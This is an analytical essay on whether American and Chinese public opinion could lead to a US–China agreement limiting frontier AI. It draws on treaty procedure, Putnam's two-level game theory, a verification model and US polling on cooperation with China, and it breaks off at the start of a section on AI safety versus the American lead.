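# Do governments follow public opinion on a treaty? The case of American and Chinese attitudes to an AI agreement

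## The argument and what it assumes

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would commit governments to limit, or jointly regulate, the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Proposals range from a joint political statement to a treaty that would stop companies from training larger systems for years or decades. Many centre on the United States and China because most frontier development happens there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task)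 until 2040. Experts surveyed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* rated a deal between the two countries the most likely route to broad and binding rules.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Some advocates expect public opinion to create it. They reason that if Americans and Chinese both want an agreement, the two governments will eventually accept one. Whether they are right depends on whether the two publics want the same agreement and whether either government would act on that shared preference.

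### The case for public pressure

PauseAI, a campaign group that began in 2023 and now has organised supporters in more than 15 countries, wants a binding treaty to halt advanced AI development. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), by Da Rui and the group's chief executive, Fournes, gives the fullest version of the case. They think there are already plenty of good arguments and policy proposals, but that politicians ignore them because they have no reason to act: "They face no political constituency that cares about existential risk."

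Da Rui and Fournes explain the mechanism with an imagined meeting. A policy expert briefs a member of the European Parliament, who mostly believes what she hears but does nothing. Acting would use up political capital and start a fight with an industry that her own government is courting, and her constituents write to her about other things. In the second version, she has had six months of messages from voters who will remember the issue at the next election, which makes it politically possible for her to agree with the same briefing. Something similar happened at PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position and asked for more public support.

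The essay uses the sociologist Charles Tilly's account of what politicians look for in a movement: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Even a clumsy letter counts, because someone took the trouble to send it. Da Rui and Fournes add that being wrong early hurts a politician's reputation more than being wrong along with everybody else, so politicians tend to keep their worries about AI private until enough respectable people have voiced them.

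Public pressure is only part of Da Rui and Fournes's plan. They list five conditions for an international pause: a public mandate visible enough to make signing politically rewarding; enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course; enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive; a technical and governance framework that is ready to use; and the ability to turn a triggering event, such as an accident, into political action. PauseAI offers to work on the public mandate, political will and readiness for a crisis, and leaves elite agreement and the framework mostly to experts and policy organisations.

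PauseAI's *Theory of Change* treats public support as already there, since most people want AI development to slow down. PauseAI expects politicians to open treaty negotiations only if they feel responsible for the problem, and to feel responsible only after citizens know of the danger and back a pause. The group cites as precedents the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. It also admits that politicians who understood the dangers might still refuse to slow development at home, because leading in AI brings economic and strategic gains. It therefore calls for an international pause. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, complains that opponents keep attacking a unilateral American pause that almost nobody proposes, and quotes PauseAI's condition that China must sign too.

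Other writers on AI policy give the public a smaller role. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (2023), by Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, defines a risk awareness moment as the point after which an audience is so worried about extreme AI risks that drastic countermeasures "become possible, though not inevitable". The relevant audience depends on the measure. A safety agreement between companies might require only their leaders to be alarmed, while government measures might require particular officials to be convinced, "and maybe also the public". On this account, alarm inside two governments could lead to a treaty even if most citizens were paying little attention to the risks.

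### Four steps

The argument from public opinion to an agreement between the United States and China comes down to four claims:

1. Majorities in both countries want an international agreement on AI.
2. The two majorities want the same agreement.
3. Each government notices what its public wants and changes its policy in response.
4. Two governments that respond to their publics can strike a deal with each other.

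Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. PauseAI's Brussels story supports only the claim that governments respond, and only for elected politicians. Beijing has no close equivalent to a legislator who counts letters because she must face the voters. Much of da Rui and Fournes's evidence on China concerns officials and scientists: a 2024 Communist Party plenum that called for oversight systems for AI safety, an official 2025 framework that added loss of control to its list of risks, and Chinese researchers who signed warnings about catastrophe. They also claim that the Chinese public is generally optimistic about AI but sharply worried about disasters, and they acknowledge that PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia yet.

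The last step can fail even when everyone is willing. Guest points out in *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* that the United States and China might both want limits on training but fail to agree on them because each fears the other would cheat. Bargaining theorists add that an agreement must fall within both countries' win-sets, where a country's win-set is all the versions its domestic approvers would accept.

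### The same worry, the same policy, the same treaty

Aligned opinion here means that majorities in two countries favour the same agreement, with the same limits and the same inspectors. A shared fear that AI will escape human control falls well short of this, and two publics may even favour the same policy, such as slower development, without favouring the same treaty. Polls often measure worry, which is easy to mistake for support for a policy or a treaty.

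Even within one country, widespread worry about AI does not always bring agreement on policy. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico Poll in which 63% of American respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind.

The gap between a policy and a treaty is wider still, because a treaty has specific terms. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that engineers count to measure the scale of training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is below what companies had already used. Governments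 would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Certain kinds of research would become illegal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections might leak secrets.

Other advocates want something looser. The article *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* urges Xi Jinping and Donald Trump to negotiate a "conditional" treaty. The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue suggests one way a condition could work. The two countries would build the machinery for a pause now and agree on a red line that would trigger it. Someone could sincerely support "an AI treaty" in a poll but accept only one of these designs. Majority support for the general idea in both countries would therefore establish much less than the argument needs, unless the survey questions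 spelled out what each side would give up.

### Responsiveness, congruence and salience

Even if the American and Chinese publics wanted the same treaty and both governments signed it, this would not show that public opinion had influenced them. Political scientists distinguish congruence, where policy matches majority opinion whatever the cause, from responsiveness, where a government changes its policy because opinion changed or because it learned what the public thought.

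Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, shows how much congruence and responsiveness can differ. A legislator's vote on a law, *Y* (1 for yes, 0 for no), is congruent when it matches *Y\**, the vote that most of the legislator's constituents prefer. The congruence of a group of legislators is the share of their votes that match. To measure responsiveness, researchers fit a line, *Y* = *α* + *βX* + *e*, where *X* is the share of constituents in favour, *α* is a constant and *e* is an error term. The slope *β* is the responsiveness, or how much more likely a yes vote becomes as support rises.

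The minimum wage illustrates the difference between responding to changes in opinion and matching opinion. If the wage is $11 and citizens who wanted $10 come to want $11, a perfectly responsive government would raise it by a dollar, to $12, and so move away from what they want. If the government did nothing, the wage would match opinion exactly.

Matsusaka tested whether responsiveness and congruence at least rise together in practice, using 4,192 votes by American state legislators on 33 laws that opponents later forced to a referendum. The referendum results showed what each district wanted on exactly the law in question. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66% of the time (congruence), where coin tosses would have given 50%. Each additional percentage point of district support went with a 1.08-point higher chance of a yes vote (responsiveness). But when Matsusaka calculated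 both measures for each law in each chamber, 66 pairs in all, high responsiveness did not predict high congruence. These were disputed state laws, which are very different from arms control. The responsiveness figure is also only a correlation, since legislators may vote as their districts wish because they grew up there and think the same way.

The distinction between congruence and responsiveness matters to a campaign. If Chinese leaders signed a treaty because they themselves feared losing control of AI, and most Chinese people happened to approve, policy would be congruent with public opinion but not responsive to it, and a campaign to organise that opinion would have changed nothing. An American president who had opposed any deal but signed a vague statement under public pressure would have been responsive, but the pro-treaty majority would still have no treaty.

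Salience is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote, protest or judge their leaders. Expressing support in a survey takes little effort, and the respondent may care more about prices or health care. In the comments below the essay by da Rui and Fournes, a volunteer with PauseAI's Australian branch recalls first meeting a politician's staff member, who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer found this hard to believe because surveys had shown four fifths of people worried about AI's harms, but later concluded that people who worry do not necessarily write letters. Page and Shapiro (1983) compared American public opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979 and found that the two tended to change in the same direction, especially after large and stable shifts of opinion on salient issues.

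### How each country enters an agreement

Public opinion can affect an agreement only through the people who have to approve it, and who those people are depends on the country and the kind of agreement.

In American law, the executive branch negotiates and signs a treaty, the Senate approves it, and the president then ratifies it, which is the domestic approval that makes it binding. Senate approval requires two-thirds of the senators present to vote for a resolution of ratification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If all 100 senators are present, 34 can defeat a treaty, and those 34 could come from just 17 states. A treaty could therefore fail in the Senate even if national polls show a comfortable majority in favor.

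Presidents usually avoid the Senate treaty process. Treaties account for less than 7 percent of American international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*. Executive agreements also bind the country under international law, but they don't need a two-thirds Senate vote. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists three legal bases that the State Department recognises for them: an earlier treaty, a statute, or the president's own constitutional powers. In recent reports to Congress, the department has relied most on statutes. Congress can also approve an agreement through the normal legislative process, which makes it a congressional-executive agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*.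 Lawyers dispute which agreements a president must send to the Senate. In practice, presidents and Congress have settled the matter more than the courts have, according to The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*.

A political statement, the lightest form of agreement, creates no legal obligation and needs no vote. Since 2022 the secretary of state has had to send Congress the text of significant non-binding instruments, but those that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt, which could matter for an understanding about military AI. An agreement that capped what private companies may train would probably need an act of Congress to make it enforceable at home, whatever its form. A president who wants a deal therefore has several ways to make one despite a reluctant Senate,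 but senators and voters cannot get one if the president is unwilling, because only the executive branch can negotiate it.

The National People's Congress' *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990) gives China's State Council, the central government, the power to conclude treaties. The foreign ministry, alone or with another department, drafts the Chinese text, and the State Council decides whether to negotiate and sign. After signature, the State Council refers important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions. The Standing Committee decides whether to ratify them, and the president ratifies accordingly. The treaties that go through this procedure include political treaties, agreements that conflict with Chinese law and agreements whose parties require ratification. Lesser agreements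 may need only the State Council's approval, or just a filing. China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* reports that the State Council added detailed rules on its own departments' part in the process, in force since January 2023.

The law's articles on signing and ratifying name only state bodies, but all of them work under the Communist Party, whose general secretary, Xi Jinping, is also the state president. The Party's top leaders would decide whether to restrict frontier AI before any ministry drafted a text. The Standing Committee's vote comes late and can be routine. China Daily reported that in October 2025 the committee ratified judicial-assistance treaties with Zimbabwe and Ethiopia at a session that also revised the Maritime Law and replaced a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. None of the officials involved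 in these decisions has to win a competitive national election.

### Leaders first, opinion after

Many scholars of foreign policy would argue that public opinion follows government instead. Security decisions depend on secret information, technical judgment and guesses about an adversary. Most citizens lack the knowledge and time to form firm views on them, so they adopt the views of leaders they trust. If so, a poll that shows the public and the government in agreement may only show that the government has persuaded people.

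In a study of whose preferences American policy follows, the political scientist Martin Gilens counted the Iraq War as a case of responsive policy because the public supported it. Bartels objects in *Muddled Majority* that the Bush administration did at least as much to shape that support as to respond to it.

AI has some of the same features. Trump has resisted slowing development, arguing that China would gain an advantage, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Goddard notes that Trump's voters are particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. They may have taken this view from Trump or voted for him because they already held it, and a single poll cannot separate the two. In China, the state has more ways to persuade the public. An article in Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security, says the Chinese government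 treats AI as a strategic capability. The article also warns against taking Chinese public acceptance of AI at face value, because people there form their views with restricted access to information.

Da Rui and Fournes, writing for PauseAI, answer part of this objection. They grant that earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, came about without a strong political constituency, but argue that companies and governments have far stronger incentives to press on with AI, so that this time only an organised public can counter them. The same incentives, however, give governments more reason to resist the public or try to change its mind. Page and Shapiro offer the advocates better support. They found in their American data that opinion influenced policy more than policy influenced opinion, although they warn against concluding that responsiveness pervades American politics, and their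 data do not cover China.

Advocates and sceptics agree that elites have to be convinced at some point, but they disagree largely about whether the public or elites change their minds first. The strongest evidence would come from cases where the public changed its mind while its leaders still held the opposite view, and the leaders then gave way.

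## What bargaining theory says about public support on both sides

Even if both governments gave way to their publics, they would still have to agree on one text, and terms that satisfy Americans may be unacceptable in Beijing. The political scientist Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains at the same time with a foreign government and with the people at home who must approve the deal, and a sensible move in one game can be a blunder in the other.

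### How the two-level game works

Putnam splits a negotiation into two stages. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's negotiators take the agreement home, where the people who must consent to it accept or reject it. The stages overlap, since negotiators sound out these people beforehand and drop ideas they expect to fail. Putnam uses "ratification" more broadly than lawyers do, to mean any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out the deal. For example, Japan's military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty in 1930. The Chinese Communist Party's top leaders would likewise count as approvers of an AI treaty, whatever formal role the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress played.

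Both sides have to approve the same text, because an amendment by either side reopens the negotiation. Approvers must choose between that text and no agreement, even if they would prefer a third option. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets (the texts that their approvers would accept) overlap. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina negotiated several tentative agreements, which were rejected in London or Buenos Aires for domestic reasons. Putnam concludes that the two countries' win-sets did not overlap at all.

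The size of a win-set depends partly on voting rules. A two-thirds requirement almost always leaves fewer acceptable texts than a simple majority would. The size also depends on what approvers expect to happen without a deal, because they can be choosier when they fear that outcome less. Alarm about AI would affect the win-set most directly through these expectations. A senator who thinks an unrestrained race could end in catastrophe may accept a treaty that a colleague who expects a safe American victory would reject.

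The size of the American lead affects that judgment. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and warns that the incentives to sign may be sensitive to the size of this lead. But according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), even a country with an 80% chance of winning the race could gain by joining a treaty, under plausible assumptions about the value of winning and the risk of disaster. The country that is behind could also offer the leader concessions.

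### An example with inspections

Suppose AI treaties differ only in how intrusive their inspections are, from 0 (none) to 100 (inspectors in every data centre at all times). Suppose also that the Americans who must approve a treaty insist on at least 60 because they doubt China would comply, while Chinese leaders accept at most 45 because they fear spying. Then no treaty would be acceptable to both sides.

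Now let opinion move the American minimum down to 50 and the Chinese maximum up to 55.

| What changes | American minimum | Chinese maximum | Treaties both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 45 | None |
| American opinion only | 50 | 45 | None |
| Chinese opinion only | 60 | 55 | None |
| Both | 50 | 55 | 50 to 55 |

Either shift alone narrows the gap from 15 points to 5, which still leaves no room for a treaty. The two shifts together open a range of possible deals. This is the best theoretical case for campaigning in both countries at once, and a reason to expect little from success in only one.

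The example assumes that opinion changes these numbers, but support for "a treaty" can rise without changing them. If a campaign raised American support from 55% to 70% and all the new supporters wanted inspections of at least 60, the minimum would not change.

The Senate adds another obstacle because a treaty needs 67 votes. If the 100 senators are ranked by the least inspection each would accept, from lowest to highest, the 67th sets the American minimum. Persuading millions of people in states whose senators already accept 50 would change the national polls but not that senator's position. China's maximum might depend on its leaders' fear of exposing military sites, which public support for a treaty would not reduce.

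People often like international rules in general more than they like being bound by them. De Vries, Hobolt and Walter (2021), in *Politicizing International Cooperation*, report 2013 survey data from more than 20 countries, not including the United States or China. For problems such as pollution, 68% of respondents thought international bodies should have the right to enforce solutions, but only 37% thought their own country should follow such bodies' decisions when its government disagreed. About a quarter of those who wanted enforcement also wanted their own government to disobey decisions it disagreed with.

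Even a text inside both win-sets can fail, because the chief negotiator has a veto. Putnam cites the Treaty of Versailles as an example. The best evidence suggests that perhaps 80% of the American public and of the Senate in 1919 would have ratified it with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted. President Woodrow Wilson refused to accept them, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing."

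### The chance that both governments act

Suppose that each government has a probability of 0.5 of acting on its public's wish for a treaty. The probability that both act is

*P*(both) = *P*(Washington acts) × *P*(Beijing acts, given that Washington does).

If each government has a 0.5 chance of responding to public support by signing the treaty, and the two decisions are independent, the chance that both sign is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves a 0.75 chance that at least one doesn't.

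The decisions are probably linked, however. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes American reluctance to accept strict limits at home unless adversaries make comparable commitments. If each government acts only when the other does, either both act or neither does, and the joint probability is at most 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. It would be lower if the two governments wait indefinitely for each other, because neither would then have a 0.5 chance of acting. If instead one of them saw the other's restraint as an opportunity to pull ahead, the joint probability would fall below 0.25, possibly to zero.

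The less responsive government also limits what the other can achieve. If Washington has a 0.5 probability of trying for a treaty and Beijing has a 0.1 probability, the probability that both try is 0.05 when they decide independently and at most 0.1 when they do not. Raising Washington's probability to 0.9 would leave that maximum at 0.1. Even if both governments tried, they would still need overlapping win-sets to reach a treaty.

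A negotiation can sometimes break a deadlock by offering people something that domestic politics could not. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to free its domestic oil prices. Putnam argues that in each country a powerful minority already wanted the policy but was losing the argument at home until foreign governments demanded it as part of a package. An AI treaty might do the same for Americans who fear the technology but don't want their country to slow down alone, because China would have to slow down too. A determined faction inside each government might do more to secure such a treaty than a large but only mildly favourable public.

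### When enthusiasm weakens a negotiator

A small win-set makes a deal less likely but can improve the terms for the side that has it. Putnam takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who thought a negotiator could gain power from a "manifest inability to make concessions". During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

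In the inspection example, a Chinese negotiator who knows that Americans will settle for 50 can hold out for 50. If American approvers would accept nothing below 54, the deal would have to be at 54 or 55. If they insisted on at least 56, there would be no deal. An eager American public therefore makes a treaty more likely and a strict one less likely. The pressure to settle is greatest when a leader could lose office by refusing a deal and the other side knows it. Domestic discontent over the Vietnam War affected the agreement that American negotiators reached in Paris.

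Beijing has less use for this tactic because diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship can less credibly claim that public opinion at home rules out a concession, although they can point to opposition from the military or rival officials. Chinese leaders' independence from public opinion also gives them a larger win-set, and so more freedom to agree.

Campaigners who make an issue more political often bring in groups that worry less about the consequences of having no agreement, which shrinks the win-set. Putnam thinks this happened on both sides of the Panama Canal talks. Wilson toured the country in 1919 hoping that involving a wider public would secure the Versailles Treaty, but he failed. Drawing more attention to AI could likewise mobilise people who want to beat China as well as people who want a pause. Appeals from China might make an agreement even harder to reach, since Putnam expects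 foreign pressure to provoke a backlash more often when people see its source as an adversary.

### Promises and audience costs

Leaders who sign a treaty may later choose to cheat, which Putnam calls voluntary defection, or be unable to deliver because those who must approve it at home refuse, which he calls involuntary defection. Fear of either can prevent a deal. Public support clearly reduces the fear of involuntary defection, because if Beijing sees that American voters want the treaty, it has less reason to expect the Senate to reject it.

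Public support may also discourage cheating through audience costs, the domestic penalties that leaders suffer for breaking public commitments or backing down from threats. As De Vries and colleagues summarise the theory, foreign governments have more reason to believe a leader who would suffer at home for going back on a position. Suppose that secretly resuming AI training would be worth 10 units to a leader, and that the public would impose a penalty of 30 if it found out. The leader would expect to lose by cheating only if the chance of exposure were above one in three, so public anger cannot deter cheating that is certain to stay secret.

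De Vries and colleagues doubt the assumption in such models that governments know how their own and foreign audiences would react. The negotiators Putnam studied at Bonn usually misjudged politics in the other countries. Public attitudes to international cooperation are also ambivalent, so a leader who breaks a treaty may be able to persuade people that the other side broke it first. Researchers have also tested in experiments whether Chinese leaders lose public support at home for backing down.

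### Opinion in the other country

An American president who wants China's signature has to think about Chinese opinion if it affects what Beijing will sign. *In Search of Soft Power* (Goldsmith and Horiuchi, 2012) tested a related idea: whether foreign publics' views of American foreign policy affect how their own governments treat the United States. It used Gallup International surveys from 2002 and 2003 in 58 countries, which asked whether American foreign policy had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on the respondent's country. It subtracted the negative share from the positive share and compared the result with three decisions each government made in 2003: whether to send troops to Iraq, whether to bring into force an agreement shielding Americans from the International Criminal Court, and how to vote on UN resolutions that Washington considered important.

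The models controlled for wealth, trade, American aid, alliances and other ties. When opinion moved from one standard deviation below the average to one above, the predicted probability of sending troops rose from 0.2% to 64.1%. The chance of an immunity agreement rose only from 0.8% to 5.6%, and agreement with American votes at the United Nations rose only from 47.5% to 55.8%. Goldsmith and Horiuchi attribute the difference to salience. Newspapers outside the United States published about ten times as many articles a month on the Iraq war as on the court.

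The jump in the troop figure is hard to take literally because it comes from a model with 11 control variables and data from 58 countries. The difference is smaller in a plain comparison, where 55% of the countries with more favourable opinion sent troops, against 21% of the others. In Turkey, for example, the cabinet agreed to let American forces open a northern front from Turkish soil, and Washington offered a large financial package, but two thirds of Turks thought American policy harmed their country, and parliament voted no.

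The study suggests that an American government seeking cooperation abroad has reason to care how foreign publics see it, at least on issues those publics follow closely. If AI became as prominent an issue as a war, Chinese goodwill towards the United States might therefore make a treaty easier for Beijing to sign. Goldsmith and Horiuchi found no significant difference between democracies and other regimes, but they had too few countries to be confident.

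### Why re-election can produce weak treaties

A government that responds to its voters may still give them a treaty with little binding force. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) seeks to explain why democracies sign so many environmental agreements that lack effective monitoring or enforcement. In its model, one country's pollution harms another. The polluting country's governing party negotiates a treaty under which the country must either clean up or face a sanction. An election follows, and the winner decides whether to comply.

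The country has a green party, which thinks the cleanup would cost fairly little, and a brown party, which thinks it would cost a lot. The median voter, whose vote decides the election, is in between. Suppose the green party puts the cost at 4, the median voter at 6 and the brown party at 8. Each party complies if the sanction would cost more than its own estimate of the cleanup. A sanction above 8 makes the treaty strong, because either party would comply, and a sanction below 4 makes it useless, because neither would. A sanction between 4 and 8 makes the treaty weak, because only the green party would comply.

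A strong treaty wins no votes for the party that signed it, since voters expect both parties to honour it. A weak treaty can win votes because the parties would respond to it differently. A green government sets the sanction just under 8. The browns would break the treaty and accept the sanction, but the median voter would rather pay 6 for the cleanup and so leans green. A brown government sets the sanction just over 4. The greens would comply, at a cost of 6 to the median voter, who would rather accept the sanction and so leans brown. If holding office is valuable enough, both kinds of government sign weak treaties, even when a strong treaty, or none, would be better for the two countries together.

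These treaties also promise too much. Let *x* be the promised cleanup, *Δ* the amount by which the browns would fall short, *q* the probability that the greens win, *b*′ the benefit of one more unit of cleanup and *c* its cost to the party that negotiates. That party chooses *x* so that

*q b*′(*x*) + (1 − *q*) *b*′(*x* − *Δ*) = *c*.

Each further unit of cleanup brings less benefit than the last, so *b*′(*x* − *Δ*) is larger than *b*′(*x*). The two can average out at *c* only if *b*′(*x*) is below *c*. The negotiator therefore asks for a larger promise than it would if it expected full compliance, because the next government may not deliver all of it.

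Battaglini and Harstad see this pattern in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. American negotiators, expecting resistance in the Senate, planned to hold emissions at their 1990 level. Vice President Al Gore, who intended to run for president in 2000, took charge and accepted a cut of 7%. After George W. Bush won that election, the government dropped its plans to ratify. In Canada, Jean Chrétien's Liberal government ratified a 6% cut. Stephen Harper's Conservatives neglected it after 2006, and Canada invoked the withdrawal clause in 2011. These cases fit the model, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that Gore and Chrétien sincerely wanted deep cuts and their successors did not.

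An American president whose voters wanted an AI treaty could gain in the same way from ambitious limits that only one political party would enforce. The comparison is imperfect because Battaglini and Harstad assume that nobody at home would clean up without a treaty, whereas some Americans want to restrain AI for their own safety. They also note that arms control treaties usually have more specific enforcement terms than environmental ones. In their model, a dictator certain to stay in power has no electoral reason to prefer a weak treaty, so the temptation would mainly affect the American president. China's leaders might still want weak terms for other reasons, such as secrecy.

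### Why support cannot replace verification

During a pause in AI development, both countries can keep acquiring computer chips, so a country that decides to cheat later has more computing power to do it with. Public enthusiasm for a pause cannot solve this problem. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled how this stockpiling affects a pause between a leading country and a follower.

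The follower advances through its own research and through what Gan calls diffusion, the absorption of ideas from the leader. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because there is less to absorb as the gap closes. Computing power doubles every six months, and research capacity grows with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating 12 months into the pause therefore catches up in 8.61 months, and one that starts after 24 months catches up in 5.74, even though the visible gap between the two countries has stayed the same.

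Gan then asks how much monitoring would keep both countries honest. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats without an answer from the other, and 1.0 if both race. Inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of *m* findings a month, so their chance of catching it within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). The other country then resumes development, and the cheater ends up with 1.0. Honesty pays if

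2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 + e^(−*mw*) × 3.2,

which works out as *m* ≥ 0.383/*w*. Shorter windows need more monitoring. But monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause over a race, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Would both countries pay for it? |
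|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8, and doubling it rules cooperation out from the start. Rivals have less time when they are more equal. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the original monitoring cost. The payoffs and costs are illustrative, and Gan does not offer the dates as forecasts. The direction of the effect is more robust than the dates. As long as computing power keeps growing and nothing else changes, the time to respond keeps shrinking.

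In this model, public support could help by making governments value the pause more and so pay for more monitoring. It would not slow the follower's catch-up or reveal a hidden training run. It might even do harm, because Gan's deterrent depends on a believable threat to resume development after catching a cheat, and a government might hesitate to do that if its voters became too attached to the pause.

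Suppose that the scale in the inspection example measures monitoring, and that a level of 40 is just enough to deter cheating on the first day. By Gan's figures, the required level would be about 56 a year later, which is above the 55 that Chinese leaders would accept even after public opinion had moved them. The American shift from 60 to 50 makes a treaty easier to sign by giving up inspection, so only the Chinese shift from 45 to 55 adds monitoring that the treaty would need to last.

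## What Americans say about an AI agreement with China

Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI and about China, but far fewer about the two together, and fewer still about the terms of a treaty. The few surveys that mention cooperation with China found large majorities in favour of it. Support shrinks when respondents have to accept that the United States might fall behind. Few voters rank AI among their most important issues.

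### Polls about working with China

The poll closest to the question of an agreement came out in September 2026, a week before Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit. YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters from 10 to 14 September for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, and ReThink Media, which helps advocacy groups with their communications. According to 余's Chinese-language news report, *民意反差：八成美國人贊成美中AI安全合作*, 79% agreed that working with China against catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI development and bioterrorism served American national security. Eighty-two percent supported common American and Chinese safety rules to make it harder for anyone to create or alter dangerous pathogens with new technology. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans throughout, but about three quarters of Republicans also favoured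 cooperation.

The sponsors' headline result is that 85% would rather work with China on AI risks than hurry to win the race. But respondents could choose only between the United States managing AI's risks responsibly and working with China to reduce them, and the United States prioritizing developing AI as fast as possible. Neither option fitted a voter who wanted strict American rules and no dealings with Beijing. Such a voter would probably have chosen the first because it included responsible management. The 79% figure has a similar weakness, since someone who worried only about nuclear weapons could have agreed.

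Support for cooperation does not depend on goodwill towards China. In the same poll, 34% thought the United States should treat China as a rival in AI development. If 85% chose cooperation, at least 19% of the sample must have given both answers. Among voters aged 65 and over, 46% saw China as a rival in AI, compared with 15% of those under 30.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative has an interest in these results because it campaigns for the kind of cooperation that respondents favoured. An earlier poll by the same sponsors and pollster shows how a headline figure can hide disagreement. In January 2026 YouGov asked 1,000 registered voters about nuclear limits with Russia, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* reported that 91% wanted a new agreement. That figure combines the 57% who wanted deeper cuts with the 34% who wanted to keep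 the existing limits. Among Republicans the two groups were almost equal, at 43% and 45%. A question about "working with China" on AI leaves much more room for such differences.

Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports mandatory testing of frontier models, polled only Republican voters. It found that 77% backed the idea of President Trump directly negotiating a set of AI rules with China. Rocco reports this result in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* but does not give the sample size or the dates. Naming Trump probably raised the figure. Republicans who would distrust a deal between "the United States and China" may trust one that their own president makes, and some of the 77% may have been expressing support for him more than for any rules.

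The best evidence on an actual treaty concerns weapons. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation runs surveys in which respondents read a briefing and the arguments on each side before they answer, and experts from both sides of the debate check the text. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers a survey that 1,202 adults completed between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The survey included a proposal for a treaty to ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control, with an international agency to enforce the ban.

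After considering the arguments on both sides, 74% of respondents supported the treaty, down from 81% a year and a half earlier, in March 2024. Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%) hardly differed. Between 74% and 81% found each argument in favour convincing. Between 60% and 64% found each opposing argument convincing, including the argument that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies the upper hand.

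This is better evidence than a bare question because respondents had already heard the objection that an opponent of the treaty would raise. But it is weak evidence about frontier AI, because a ban on one kind of weapon would affect ordinary Americans little, while a limit on frontier training would also hold back medical research, office software and the share prices of large companies. The programme's 2024 survey, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, is closer to the subject, and found that voters favoured American work towards an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects.

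The polls show that many Americans would accept some agreement with China, but not which terms they would accept. A voter could give the majority answer to every question and still reject Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

### When the American lead is at stake

Many politicians reject limits on AI because China might overtake the United States, so several pollsters have asked Americans to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China. The results range from a near tie to an overwhelming majority for one option, mostly because the pollsters described the drawbacks of different options.

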